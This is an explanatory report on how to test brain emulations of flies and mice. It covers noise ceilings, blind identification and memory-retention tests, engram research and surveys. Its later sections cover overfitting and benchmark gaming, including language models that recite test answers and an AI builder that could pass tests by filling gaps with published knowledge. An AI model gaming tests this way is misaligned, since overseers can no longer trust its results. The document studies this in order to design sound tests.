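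Testers can run an emulation hundreds of times from the same starting point and average the results, which brings its reliability close to 1. They can't do this with the original, because it is dead. In the example, measuring the emulations perfectly would raise the ceiling only to 0.77. Averaging two recording sessions for each original, instead of using one, would raise the originals' reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 if the noise in the two sessions was unrelated. Both improvements together would raise the ceiling to 0.87.

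Within a session, noise in a fly's measured turning bias comes mainly from having too few turns. Suppose flies' true biases have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After 50 turns, a fly's score is typically off by about 7 points, and the reliability is about 0.67. The flies in the large collection averaged 435 turns each, which would give a reliability of about 0.95. A few of those flies appeared to turn almost always left or almost always right, but most of these extreme flies had made fewer than 50 turns, so their records probably exaggerated their biases. Testers who chose the most extreme flies to scan, hoping for an easy match, could end up with ordinary flies and misleading records.

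A test based on the preference measured in the odour experiment could hardly distinguish a good emulation from a bad one, because the ceiling is low and the reliabilities used to calculate it are uncertain. Converted from shares of variation into correlations, the reliability was about 0.35 for a fly's choice and 0.88 for its neural activity, which puts the ceiling at about 0.55. Churgin and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.45, which looks close to that ceiling. But when they allowed for the uncertainty in the reliabilities, they estimated that neural activity would explain 46% of the variation in preference if all the noise were removed, with a 90% interval from 6% to 90%.

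Walking towards stripes would work better. Its reliability is about 0.75, so even a perfect measurement of wiring couldn't correlate with a fly's score at more than about 0.87. Linneweber and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67, which suggests that the asymmetry accounts for much of the lasting difference between flies and the rest of the brain accounts for some of it.

A high correlation isn't enough. If every emulation had half its original's turning bias, the correlation between their true biases would be perfect, but every emulation would be wrong. Testers should also report how far, on average, each emulation's score is from its original's.

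### An identification test

Testers could ask more directly whether someone can tell which emulation came from which animal. With ten flies, the test might go like this:

1. Researchers raise ten flies of the same inbred strain, sex and age together, and record each fly's quirks over several days.
2. They scan all ten brains and give the builders the scans under code numbers, without the records of behaviour.
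3. The builders make ten emulations, and testers run each one in a virtual copy of the arena where the originals were recorded.
4. A judge who doesn't know the codes compares each emulation with all ten records and picks the closest.

The judge considers each emulation separately, so two emulations can end up with the same record. Someone guessing at random would be right about each emulation with probability 0.1, and would get one right out of ten on average. The probability of getting at least five right is

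$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k} \approx 0.0016$$

or about 1 in 600. Three or more would happen by luck about 7% of the time, so it wouldn't be convincing. The rules need to be fixed in advance, because small changes affect the odds. If the judge had to use each record exactly once, a random guesser would get five or more right with probability 0.0037, more than twice as often.

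A generic model does badly on this test. If the builders ignored the scans and submitted ten copies of one accurate model of an average fly, the judge would match all ten to the record of the fly closest to average, and only one match would be correct.

Requiring five correct matches out of ten animals is quite demanding. An emulation method good enough for the judge to be right half the time would still fail about 38% of such tests, so a failure should lead to a larger test before anyone gives up on the method. At the prices Schons estimates, each set of ten fly maps would cost a few million dollars.

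The judge will need more than one quirk. Suppose each quirk reliably sorts flies into three equally common groups, such as left-turners, right-turners and those with no preference. With one quirk, the chance that at least one of the other nine flies matches the original is 97%. The chance of a match on every quirk falls to 29% with three unrelated quirks and under 4% with five. Real scores contain noise, so testers would want more than five. The quirks also have to be nearly independent, or the extra ones add little. In the large collection of maze data, a fly's turning bias had a correlation of only 0.036 with the number of turns it made, so those two would work well together.

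Scanning ten mice for this purpose would be too expensive in the near future, but filming mice is cheap by comparison. Researchers could therefore record 100 similar mice, pick one at random and scan only that one. By luck alone, the emulation would have a 1% chance of resembling the scanned mouse more than any of the other 99. This would test whether the emulation had captured anything individual, but a match would be weaker evidence about the method than ten matches would be, because it would involve only one animal.

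An emulation can pass an identification test without being very accurate. If the original fly turned left 80% of the time and the other flies about 40%, an emulation that turned left 65% of the time would be matched to the right fly but still be noticeably wrong. Judging how good the match is also requires the noise ceiling and the average error.

### What could make the result misleading

Some quirks come from the body. A fly with one short leg might veer to one side whatever its brain was doing. Buchanan and colleagues found that turning bias was unrelated to differences in leg length, the direction in which the gut twists, or how the fly folds its wings. Silencing certain neurons in the central complex, a brain region that helps plan movement, made flies' biases more extreme. Turning bias is therefore a reasonable test of a brain model, but testers would have to check whether each of the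 other quirks comes from the brain. Flies that wandered between the stripes walked straighter when researchers covered one eye, so testers could mistake the effect of a damaged eye for a difference in the brain.

Quirks that come from an animal's body could lead testers to reject a good brain model or accept a bad one. If the original animal limped because of its body, an accurate model of its brain would not limp in a standard body, but a bad model might limp in a careful copy of the original's body. Testers could check where a quirk comes from by putting each brain model into several different bodies. If the quirk appears with the same body whichever brain model is in it, it is little evidence about the brain.

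An animal's behaviour also depends on its mood and circumstances. An individual fly's turning bias can differ between light and darkness. *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster* reports tests of individual flies at different temperatures, with different visual cues and in arenas of different shapes. At least one of three traits always stayed consistent, but which one depended on what had changed. The journal's editors, whose comments appear with the paper, asked for a more cautious general claim because consistency varied between measures. Testers should reproduce the conditions of the original recordings as closely as they can. They should also test the emulation in some new conditions in which they recorded the original animal too, to see whether its behaviour changes in the same way.

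Age causes a different problem. A record made when a mouse was two months old may no longer describe it at five months, so the last recordings before the scan should count most. An emulation that can learn will also change as it runs. If testers leave it in a virtual enclosure for weeks, it may become a different mouse from its original for the same reasons that identical mice grow apart. They should start each test from a fresh copy, and run several copies side by side to measure how quickly they diverge. (Whether the copies also retain what the original had learned needs a test of its own.)

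The most serious problem is that builders could take the animal's quirks from records of its behaviour instead of from the scan. A builder who knew that the original turned left 70% of the time could take a generic model and strengthen its left-steering neurons until it did the same. With enough records, the builder could repeat this for every quirk on the list. The judge would then match the emulation to the right animal, but the match would show only that the builder had copied the animal's behaviour, which can be done without a scan.

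The builders should not see the behavioural records until they have submitted the finished emulations. A separate group should make the recordings, choose which quirks to test and hold the codes that link scans to animals. Such blinding is ordinary practice in good laboratories. When Churgin and colleagues examined the synaptic protein, the person who dissected, imaged and analysed the brains did not know how any of the flies had behaved.

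Recordings of neural activity are harder to handle, because builders may need them to set the numbers in their models. Activity in the neurons that steer a fly would reveal its turning bias almost as well as a film would. Churgin and colleagues even trained a simple program to recognise individual flies from their neural responses to smells. Testers could give the builders recordings from other flies, or recordings from the original fly that don't involve the quirks being tested, though the second kind could still reveal something about those quirks.

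A further control would show whether an emulation's individuality came from the scan or the neural recordings. Testers could secretly give the builders a scan of one fly and recordings from another, then see which fly the emulation resembled. If it resembled the recorded fly, the method had mostly learned to imitate activity, whereas a resemblance to the scanned fly would mean that the individuality came from the structure of the brain.

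## Would an emulated animal remember what the original learned?

An animal's individuality includes its memories as well as its unlearned quirks. Suppose researchers train a fly to avoid an odour by pairing it with electric shocks, then scan the fly's brain the next day. A retention test would check whether the emulation built from the scan also avoids that odour. A new-learning test would check whether the emulation can learn to avoid an odour the original never encountered.

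An emulation could pass either test and fail the other. If the original stored what it learned in the strengths of its synapses, a model with the right strengths could avoid the odour even if they never changed again. But without that plasticity, it would fail the new-learning test, because punishing it would leave no lasting trace. It would be like a patient who remembers life before a brain injury but can't form new memories. A model with synapse strengths typical of a fly and a good learning rule could learn new things but wouldn't remember anything its original had learned.

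Asis (2026) points out in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* that whole-brain fly models have mostly kept every synapse fixed. A few programmers, however, have started to add plasticity. Nobody can even test whether the fixed models retain what the mapped flies had learned, because there is no record of it.

### How a fly learns to avoid an odour

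Researchers understand odour learning in flies better than almost any other kind of memory. It happens in the mushroom body:

1. An odour excites receptor neurons, which pass the signal through a region called the antennal lobe to the mushroom body.
2. In the mushroom body, the odour makes a small share of the Kenyon cells fire. Different odours activate different sets of these cells, so the set that fires identifies the odour.
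3. The Kenyon cells connect to output neurons. Some output neurons make the fly approach an odour and others make it stay away.
4. A shock makes certain dopamine neurons fire. If their dopamine arrives while the Kenyon cells are active, it weakens the synapses from those cells to the approach neurons.
5. The next time the fly meets the odour, the same Kenyon cells fire but the approach neurons respond less, so the fly tends to avoid it. Another odour activates mostly different Kenyon cells, whose synapses are as strong as before.

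Asis added this mechanism to Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model and allowed only the 18,674 connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons to change. In each of 30 trials, Asis stimulated one type of receptor neuron to represent an odour and 12 dopamine neurons to represent a punishment. The approach neurons' response to the punished odour fell from 11.3 spikes per second to 0.3. Their response to a second, unpunished odour changed about an eighth as much. When Asis punished the second odour instead, the results were reversed.

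This result depended on changes Asis made to the model as well as on the wiring map. At first the antennal lobe produced nearly the same signal for every odour, probably because the model lacks the electrical links between neurons that real flies have there. Asis reversed the effect of 44 neurons to separate the odours, then made the connections into the Kenyon cells eight times stronger so that enough of those cells would fire. With connections only six times stronger, the model learned about half as much. Asis also wrote the learning rule and chose which neurons would deliver the punishment. The model is good evidence that a fly's wiring can support learning about particular odours, but not that a model built straight from a scan would learn.

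Liu's warning about tuning a model until it works also applies here. In Liu's mushroom body model, the real wiring beat a shuffled version in 51% of all the settings tested, but in 88% of the settings where the model learned well.

Learning an odour and keeping the memory can also depend on different neurons. *The Connectome and the Quest for the Functional Logic* (2026), a review of research on the fly's sense of smell, notes that models of learning rarely include the contribution of a giant neuron called DPM. Flies can still learn an odour when experimenters disturb DPM's output, but they need that output afterwards to consolidate the memory. An emulation with a faulty DPM might therefore seem to learn normally if testers checked its memory only within minutes of training.

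### What a scan would have to detect

After training, the changeable connections in Asis's model were on average only about 2% weaker, yet the approach neurons had almost stopped responding to the punished odour. The average change was small because each odour activated only 5.5 to 8.9% of the Kenyon cells, and most of the weakening was in the connections from those cells. To capture the memory, a scan would have to measure the strength of individual connections, because it could get the average exactly right and still miss the memory completely.

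Electron microscope images may not be enough to recover the memory. Fly models usually estimate the strength of a connection by counting its synapses. If training removes synapses, the count will show the change. But if the synapses remain and release less of their signalling chemical, the count will stay the same, and the emulation will approach the odour as if the training had never happened. Builders would then need another sign of strength, such as the size of each synapse or the proteins in it.

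Before anyone builds an emulation, researchers could train some flies and not others, scan only the mushroom bodies, and look for differences in the connections from the Kenyon cells that respond to the odour paired with punishment. If they found none, a retention test based on the same kind of scan would be a waste of money.

### A blind test of retention

The test itself could work like this:

1. Researchers take 20 flies of the same strain, sex and age. They choose ten at random and shock them when they smell odour A, and shock the other ten when they smell odour B. Every fly smells both odours equally often and receives the same number of shocks.
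2. A day later, they preserve and scan the brains. They give the builders the scans under code numbers and keep the training records secret.
3. The builders submit 20 finished emulations.
4. Testers who don't know the codes let each emulation choose between the two odours and note which one it avoids.
5. Someone else then opens the records and counts how many emulations avoided the odour that their originals had learned to avoid.

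If the emulations contained no trace of the training and each was equally likely to avoid either odour, the probability of 15 or more correct results would be

$$\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.021$$

or about 1 in 48. Fourteen or more would happen by luck almost 6% of the time.

Using two odours prevents natural preferences from being mistaken for memories. If flies dislike odour A, emulations without any memory might all avoid it, but only ten of the 20 would be correct.

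A method that works fairly well could still fail this test. If each emulation had a 70% chance of avoiding the right odour, the group would reach the pass mark of 15 only 42% of the time. At 80%, it would pass about four times in five. To check that the training worked, researchers should also test flies that they trained in the same way but did not scan. Testing the scanned flies themselves before the scan would be riskier, because a fly that meets the odour without a shock may start to learn that the odour is safe.

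Testers could rerun each emulation from the same saved state, which is impossible with the original fly. This helps if the flies remember their training but don't always act on it. Suppose each fly would avoid the right odour 80% of the time. If testers ran an accurate emulation 100 times and took its more frequent choice, they would almost always identify that odour. But if a fifth of the flies had never learned anything, rerunning their emulations would not help.

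If the builders need recordings of neural activity from the same flies, researchers should make them before training, so that the builders can't use them to work out which odour each fly learned to avoid.

If the emulations fail, the memory might still be in the synapses. Asis's first version would have failed a retention test even with a perfect copy of a trained fly's synapses, because it couldn't tell odours apart. Testers should therefore check that odours A and B activate different Kenyon cells in the emulation before concluding that the scan missed the memory.

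Each fly in this test remembers only one of two possible things. It makes sense to test a richer memory in an expensive animal. Researchers could teach a mouse a route through a maze with six left-or-right choices, picking one of the 64 possible routes at random. Its emulation would have about a 1.6% chance of taking the right route on the first attempt by luck, so one success would provide roughly as much evidence as 15 correct flies out of 20. It would be wise to repeat the test with a second mouse, in case the first emulation naturally favoured that route.

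### Testing new learning

To test whether an emulation can learn, researchers could start two identical copies and give both the same odour and the same number of punishments. One copy would receive the punishments with the odour, and the other at different times. Because the copies start out identical, researchers could be much surer than with two living flies that a lasting difference came from pairing the odour with punishment. They would then compare the emulation's progress with that of living flies of the same strain.

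A single round of training wouldn't be enough to tell which learning rule an emulated fly follows. Asis connected the model to a virtual fly body walking towards an odour and compared two rules. Under one, dopamine could only weaken synapses, while under the other, based on measurements in living flies, it weakened them if it arrived with or after the odour and strengthened them if it arrived before. The first round of punishment slowed the fly from 2.14 millimetres per second to about 0.2 under either rule.

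Both rules would have passed a test that stopped after the first round of training. The difference appeared when Asis tried to reverse the training by delivering the dopamine before the odour. With the timing rule, the fly returned to about 97% of its original speed, and it unlearned and relearned in all four cycles. With the simpler rule, it recovered to less than half its original speed the first time and hardly at all after that.

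Testers should also check how the emulation forgets. During a pause in Asis's experiment, the synapses kept 74% of their weakening, but that figure followed directly from a recovery rate Asis had chosen, so it isn't evidence of how flies forget. A model with no plasticity would never forget, and repeating a retention test after several simulated weeks could reveal that error.

New learning shouldn't wipe out old memories either. When Asis trained the model on a second odour, the model kept 88% of the change from training on the first. It kept 69% in a single run that also included connections of fewer than five synapses, which the main version leaves out. Depending on which weak connections it includes, an emulation might therefore pass a retention test when first switched on but lose the original's memories as it learned new ones.

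### Do memories survive when the brain stops?

A scan can capture only what remains after a brain has stopped working and technicians have preserved it. If long-term memories depended on neurons continuing to fire, they would be gone before the scan began.

The most direct animal evidence comes from worms. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Vita-More and Barranco (2015) exposed very young worms to benzaldehyde, a chemical that smells of almonds. They then froze some of the worms slowly and vitrified others, cooling them so fast that the water in them turned to glass without forming ice crystals. They revived the worms and tested them as adults. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals*, lead researcher Vita-More (2015) explains that the worms had smelled the chemical with their food, and that the test took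 place five days later. Trained worms responded to the chemical about twice as strongly as untrained ones, whether or not the researchers had frozen them.

Alcor, a cryonics organisation, funded the work. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, which shares an author with the worm study, reports that nobody has independently replicated the result. If it is right, at least one kind of memory can survive a complete halt in the worm's activity. But the researchers revived the same worms, with all their molecules still in place. They did not have to find the memory or copy it, so it could be stored in a chemical detail that no current scan records.

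Similar evidence comes from operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* reports that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality, but warns that short-term memory probably depends on more fragile states of the brain's cells. An emulated animal or person might therefore lack memories of the last part of the original's life, so researchers should leave some time between training an animal and scanning it.

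### Where are a mouse's memories?

The physical trace of a memory is called an engram. Since 2012, researchers have been able to label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something and later switch them on with light, which makes the mouse behave as though it remembers. Researchers have since also erased particular memories, created artificial ones and linked separate memories together, according to Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*

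In 2015, Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues taught mice to fear a particular cage, then caused amnesia with a drug that blocks the production of new proteins. The next day, the mice showed little fear in the cage, but they froze when the researchers used light to activate neurons that had been labelled because they were active during training. The drug had prevented the usual strengthening of synapses, yet the labelled neurons had kept their connections with one another. An emulation could likewise contain a memory that the usual cues fail to bring back. If researchers had labelled the neurons in the original animal and the scan recorded the labels, testers could activate the same neurons in the emulation before deciding that the memory was missing.

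A more recent experiment also suggests that strong synapses may not be essential to memory. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention* (2026), Kazumasa Tanaka, Yu-Ju Lin and colleagues put trained mice into artificial hibernation. WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026) reports that the mice lost more than half the synapses in the hippocampus, large and small alike, but remembered as well as before. The surviving synapses included clusters that had been active together during learning and groups in which one sending terminal contacts several receiving neurons or branches. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that the arrangement of these synapses matters more than their individual sizes.

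If they are right, an emulation might keep a memory despite errors in many synapses, as long as the important clusters were accurate. Measuring the size of every synapse could then be less useful than it seems. But the experiment doesn't show that the surviving synapses contain the whole memory, and nobody has tried to reconstruct a memory from them.

Other studies disagree about what to look for in a scan. Kwon's *Learning Enhances Synapses Between “Memory Cells” in Mice* describes an experiment in which the connections between neurons involved in a memory became larger and denser. In a 2025 paper, Uytiepo and colleagues found that such neurons were not much more likely to connect with each other than with other neurons. The memory neurons gained connections through terminals that contact several partners, whether or not those partners had taken part in the memory. Both findings could be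 true, since the experiments were different, but researchers don't yet have a reliable way to recognise a memory in a scan.

An emulation might work even if no one had decoded a memory. Builders who copied every relevant connection accurately would not need to know which ones held the memory, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read. But they do need to know which details to copy, and a successful decoding would help settle that.

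### The memory-decoding prize

Kenneth Hayworth and the Brain Preservation Foundation set up a prize to encourage work such as decoding a mouse's fear of a sound using only images of its preserved brain. *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* (Hayworth, 2019) describes a plan for four awards of $25,000 a year for ten years, for progress in understanding memory, preserving brains and mapping them.

According to the podcast Brain Inspired, there is a $100,000 prize for anyone who can identify one non-trivial memory from a map of an animal's synapses. The prize was still on offer in December 2025, when Middlebrooks (2025) published a panel discussion about it, *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* The panel discussed obstacles including slow proofreading and disagreement about what makes a memory "non-trivial". Identifying which of two odours a fly had learned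 to avoid might be too simple to count, but identifying a learned route through a maze would probably count.

### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Respondents agreed much less about whether a specific memory could in principle be extracted from a perfect static record of a brain, down to its individual molecules; 45.6% thought it could and 32.1% did not.

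The researchers also asked about brains preserved by an existing method, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. The median estimate was a 41% chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, with few near the median, so the median does not represent a shared view.

The median estimate was a 40% chance that an emulation would reproduce the original's long-term memories if its builders had only a structural map of that animal and recordings from others of its species. The estimate rose to 62% if they also had recordings from the same animal. A human emulation would be closer to the first case, because nobody can record most of a living person's neurons.

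The survey also asked when someone would first emulate each of three species. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These dates are weak evidence. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists the researchers reached took part, and few neuroscientists work on emulation. The respondents also answered before some of the recent progress in mapping brains, so they might give earlier dates today. The order is more informative than the years. The median respondent expected a gap of about 60 years between the first mouse and the first human, which suggests that most thought much work would remain after emulating a mouse.

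### Memories that animals can't test

Memories in small animals are short-lived by human standards. In worm research, "long-term" usually means 12 to 24 hours after learning, according to *Neural mechanisms of dopamine function in learning and memory in Caenorhabditis elegans*. Mammals can remember for much longer. Beauvieux, Werner and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory on ice* that wild ground squirrels that had learned a maze still outperformed newcomers after nine months of hibernation. But a person may remember a childhood home for 70 years, far longer than the few years a mouse lives.

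Old memories may also be stored in different parts of the brain from new ones. As memories of a place age, they depend less on the hippocampus and more on the neocortex, according to the mouse research summarised in Carboncopies Foundation's *Neocortical synaptic engrams for remote contextual memories* (2025). Scanning a mouse the day after training would therefore be a poor test of whether old memories survive. Researchers could improve the test by teaching each mouse one thing months before the scan and another shortly before it, but they would still have no evidence about memories that are decades old.

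Hayworth gives a reason to think that results from animals might apply to humans. People use different brain regions to remember events, skills, general knowledge and emotional associations, but all these regions seem to store information by changing the strength of similar synapses. If so, an emulated mouse that remembered a route and a frightening sound would be some evidence that the method could preserve human memories too. Hayworth acknowledges that the evidence for a common mechanism is far from conclusive and that there are possible exceptions. Flies would provide weaker evidence than mice, because the synapses that change when a fly learns an odour are quite different from those in a mammal's cortex.

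Even if animals and people store memories by the same mechanism, animal tests would leave autobiographical memory largely untested. A laboratory animal usually learns one simple thing over many trials, and passes the test if it acts on what it learned. A person remembers events that happened only once, can say who was there and roughly when, and connects them with thousands of others. A method that blurred the weakest synapses might preserve a fly's fear of an odour and a mouse's route through a maze, but lose most of a person's memories of ordinary days. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did not ask separately about different kinds of long-term memory, so their survey doesn't show whether neuroscientists are less hopeful about preserving autobiographical memories than skills or fears.

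## How could builders pass a fixed set of animal tests without copying brains well?

An emulation method is overfitted if it does well on the tests its builders used to develop it but worse on new tests of the same abilities. This can happen without cheating, because builders who keep whatever raises the score will slowly fit their method to the details of the tests, including details that have nothing to do with copying a brain.

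Builders can most easily overfit a model to a test they know in advance. In September 2026 a video circulated of a simulated fly playing Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slash at blocks in time to music. Mineault reports that, according to its maker, the model was overtrained on one track and fails on others. It also makes little use of visual input. Someone who saw it play only that track could easily think it had learned the game.

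Builders can also overfit to particular animals. If they used the same ten flies in every round of testing, they would keep the changes to their method that improved results for those ten, and the method would come to work better on them than on other flies. Builders can overfit to a laboratory's conditions too. If one laboratory's flies hug the wall because its arena is unevenly lit, a model tuned to hug the wall would score well there and badly elsewhere.

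Overfitting to a species is harder to spot, because it can look like good biology. Asis had to correct the fly model by hand before it could learn odours properly. Those corrections may be right for flies, but Asis chose them knowing what a fly should be able to do, and nobody has a similar list of abilities for the next species. Using values that researchers have measured in other flies is less worrying, because builders could do the same for a mouse.

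### How much can luck add to a score?

Suppose a test suite gives marks out of 100, the pass mark is 80, and each score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A builder makes 1,000 variants of an emulation, all of which deserve 75. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be

$$75 + 2 \times e_{1000} \approx 75 + 2 \times 3.24 \approx 81.5$$

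where $e_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best variant looks about 6.5 points better than it is, and passes. A single variant would have passed only 0.6% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is 99.8%. The luck grows slowly with the number of variants: about 3 points for ten, 5 for a hundred and just under 10 for a million.

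Rerunning the variants on the same flies won't help if the error comes from which flies happened to be in the test, because a variant that happens to suit those flies will do well every time. The builder has to test the winner on other flies, where its average score will go back to 75.

Real variants are usually similar, which reduces the problem. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gain from luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 3.2 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related AI models can require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a builder tried or how similar they were.

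Some variants will also be truly better than others, so selection does some good. If true quality varied as much as the random error, the top scorer among 1,000 variants would be about 9 points above the average, and roughly half of that lead would be real. Choosing the winner this way is fine as long as nobody reports its winning score as a measure of its quality.

AI companies have selected models this way. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by having people vote between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. The researchers also entered two identical copies of their own model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

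### How does feedback wear out a hidden test?

Even if testers keep the answers secret, builders can work them out by retaking the test. In the memory test, 20 flies have each learned to avoid one of two odours. Suppose testers report how many of the 20 emulations chose correctly, and a builder's first entry scores 11. The builder then reverses one emulation's preference and resubmits. If the score rises to 12, that fly's answer is now right, and if it falls to 10, the earlier answer was right. After 20 submissions the builder knows what every fly learned, and the next entry can score 20 out of 20 without recovering any memories from a scan.

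Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed the same effect in random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate on the hidden examples.

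Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits how much each answer reveals about the hidden data. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and a program compares it with the result from the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the program confirms only that. If they don't, it returns a correction with random noise added. After a set number of corrections, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues also proved a limit on how much feedback can raise the risk of an undeserved pass. Suppose any emulation chosen without feedback would have at most a probability $\beta$ of passing undeservedly. There are at most $2^k$ possible sequences of $k$ yes-or-no answers, so after $k$ answers the probability for the next submission is at most $2^k\beta$. Ten answers could multiply the risk by up to 1,024. The risk grows much more slowly if the only feedback is "failed" and testing stops at the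 first pass. Before each attempt the builder then knows only that the earlier ones failed, so ten attempts multiply the risk by at most ten. Even that can be too much for a weak test. A guesser passes the 20-fly test about once in 48 tries, so a builder allowed 48 independent guesses would have a 63% chance of passing at least once.

Reusing a test doesn't always do as much damage as the theory allows. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade to compare image-recognition programs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed, and the newest programs fell slightly less than the older ones. If years of tuning to the old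 photographs had caused the drop, the newest programs should have fallen furthest. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

This result eases the worry about reusing tests but raises another about differences between laboratories. Small differences in how two groups chose photographs changed scores by about as much as five years of progress had. So if an emulated fly does worse in a second laboratory, testers should run living flies in both. If the living flies' behaviour changes consistently between laboratories and the emulation's doesn't, the emulation has probably been fitted to the first laboratory. If the living flies show no such change, the fault may lie in how the second laboratory set up its virtual arena.

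More recent evidence from AI, however, suggests that reusing tests can inflate scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when researchers slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop could again be because the new tasks were harder. It is harder to explain away the paper's other main result, that some models could recite test questions and their answers word for word without being shown them. When the researchers gave no credit for questions a model could recite, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went from first to last of four models, and its average fell from 85.2 to 68.6.

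### What changes when the builder is a capable AI?

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* documents cases where AI systems have already passed tests without meeting the tests' purpose. An AI that builds emulations might do the same without anyone intending it, because it can try far more variants than a human team and has read far more.

If the builder is an AI that has read every paper on fly behaviour, it knows how often flies groom, what they do when a shadow looms, and which neurons make them extend the proboscis. These facts are not held out from it, even if the testers have never shown it their tests. A small amount of exposure can make a large difference. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that small language models with a single copy of a mathematics test in their training data did better on that test than they were projected to do with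 endless training on clean data. The study used one test and models of up to 344 million parameters, so the effect may differ in size for a large AI, or for facts about flies.

Builders can legitimately use published knowledge, and any sensible one would, but it makes a pass harder to interpret. If the scan missed something and the AI filled the gap with what flies usually do, the emulation would behave like a fly, and the testers would credit the scan. The same AI would have been trained on far more text about people than about flies, so it could fill gaps in a human scan even more convincingly.

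Testers can avoid this by asking about things that nobody could have read, such as a maze route they picked at random. Knowing all about mice wouldn't help the AI guess the route, as long as the testers keep the record on a computer it can't reach. Facts about the whole species are harder to protect, but testers can use ones that nobody has discovered yet, by asking for the emulation's prediction and then doing the experiment on living flies for the first time.

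This gives tests of individual memory an advantage over tests of normal behaviour when the builder is an AI. An emulated fly's lifelike behaviour may come largely from published research on flies. But if testers train the fly according to a secret coin toss before the scan, and the emulation's choices match the result, that information almost certainly came from the brain.

### A contest with secret answers

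Biologists have run blind tests of this kind since 1994. In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, teams receive the sequence of building blocks in a protein and predict its three-dimensional shape before the measured shape is public. In the 2024 round, 110 research groups took part and there were 101 targets (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Rounds take place every two years with new targets, so teams cannot tune their methods to the answers in advance.

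CASP's rules address many of the problems above. Expert teams get two weeks for most targets, automatic programs get 72 hours, and each team can submit up to five models of a structure, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*. Under CASP's published rules (2026), assessors can't compete in the parts they judge, and entrants may not contact them directly. Teams must describe their methods if they want the assessors to recognise their work. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the assessors don't know whose predictions they are ranking.

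In the 2020 round, AlphaFold2 often matched the accuracy of experiments on single proteins, and critics couldn't put its success down to tuning on the answers. A brain emulation that passed a similar contest would deserve similar confidence. The organisers also move the contest towards problems that current methods handle badly. For 2026 they chose categories such as immune complexes, where AI had not yet done well. Testers of animal emulations could also keep changing their tests, because a fixed set would get easier to pass each year even if the emulations didn't improve.

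Even CASP leaves some room for selection. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the top groups' lead shrank when assessors counted only each group's first model. A test of emulations should therefore accept one submission per animal. Builders could still make many candidates and choose between them privately, provided they choose without seeing the answers. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that a Chinese team that won several categories in the 2026 round did this, generating candidates with several prediction programs and then picking the most promising.

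Repeating an old test doesn't make it a blind test if the answers have since been published. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* mentions a benchmark on which general-purpose AI models beat the best automated methods from the early CASP protein-structure contests under the same conditions. But those methods had to predict unpublished structures, which a modern AI may have seen in its training data. For the same reason, flies whose brain maps and behaviour are already public are poor subjects for testing an AI builder.

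A contest for emulations would cost much more per target than CASP. Laboratories work out protein structures for their own reasons and share them with CASP, and the main inconvenience to them is having to block public access to the structures. No laboratory routinely trains, films and maps whole flies. CASP planned 50 to 100 targets for 2026, and mapping 50 flies would cost at least $10 million at the prices Schons estimates. An animal's behaviour is also much noisier than a protein's shape, so assessors would learn less from each target.

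### Which remedies are worth the cost?

Freezing the method takes little effort, and most other remedies depend on it. The builder gives an independent group a complete copy of the software, including every rule for turning a scan into an emulation. Any later change counts as a new entry. Testers write their tests only after the handover, so the builder can't have tuned the software to them.

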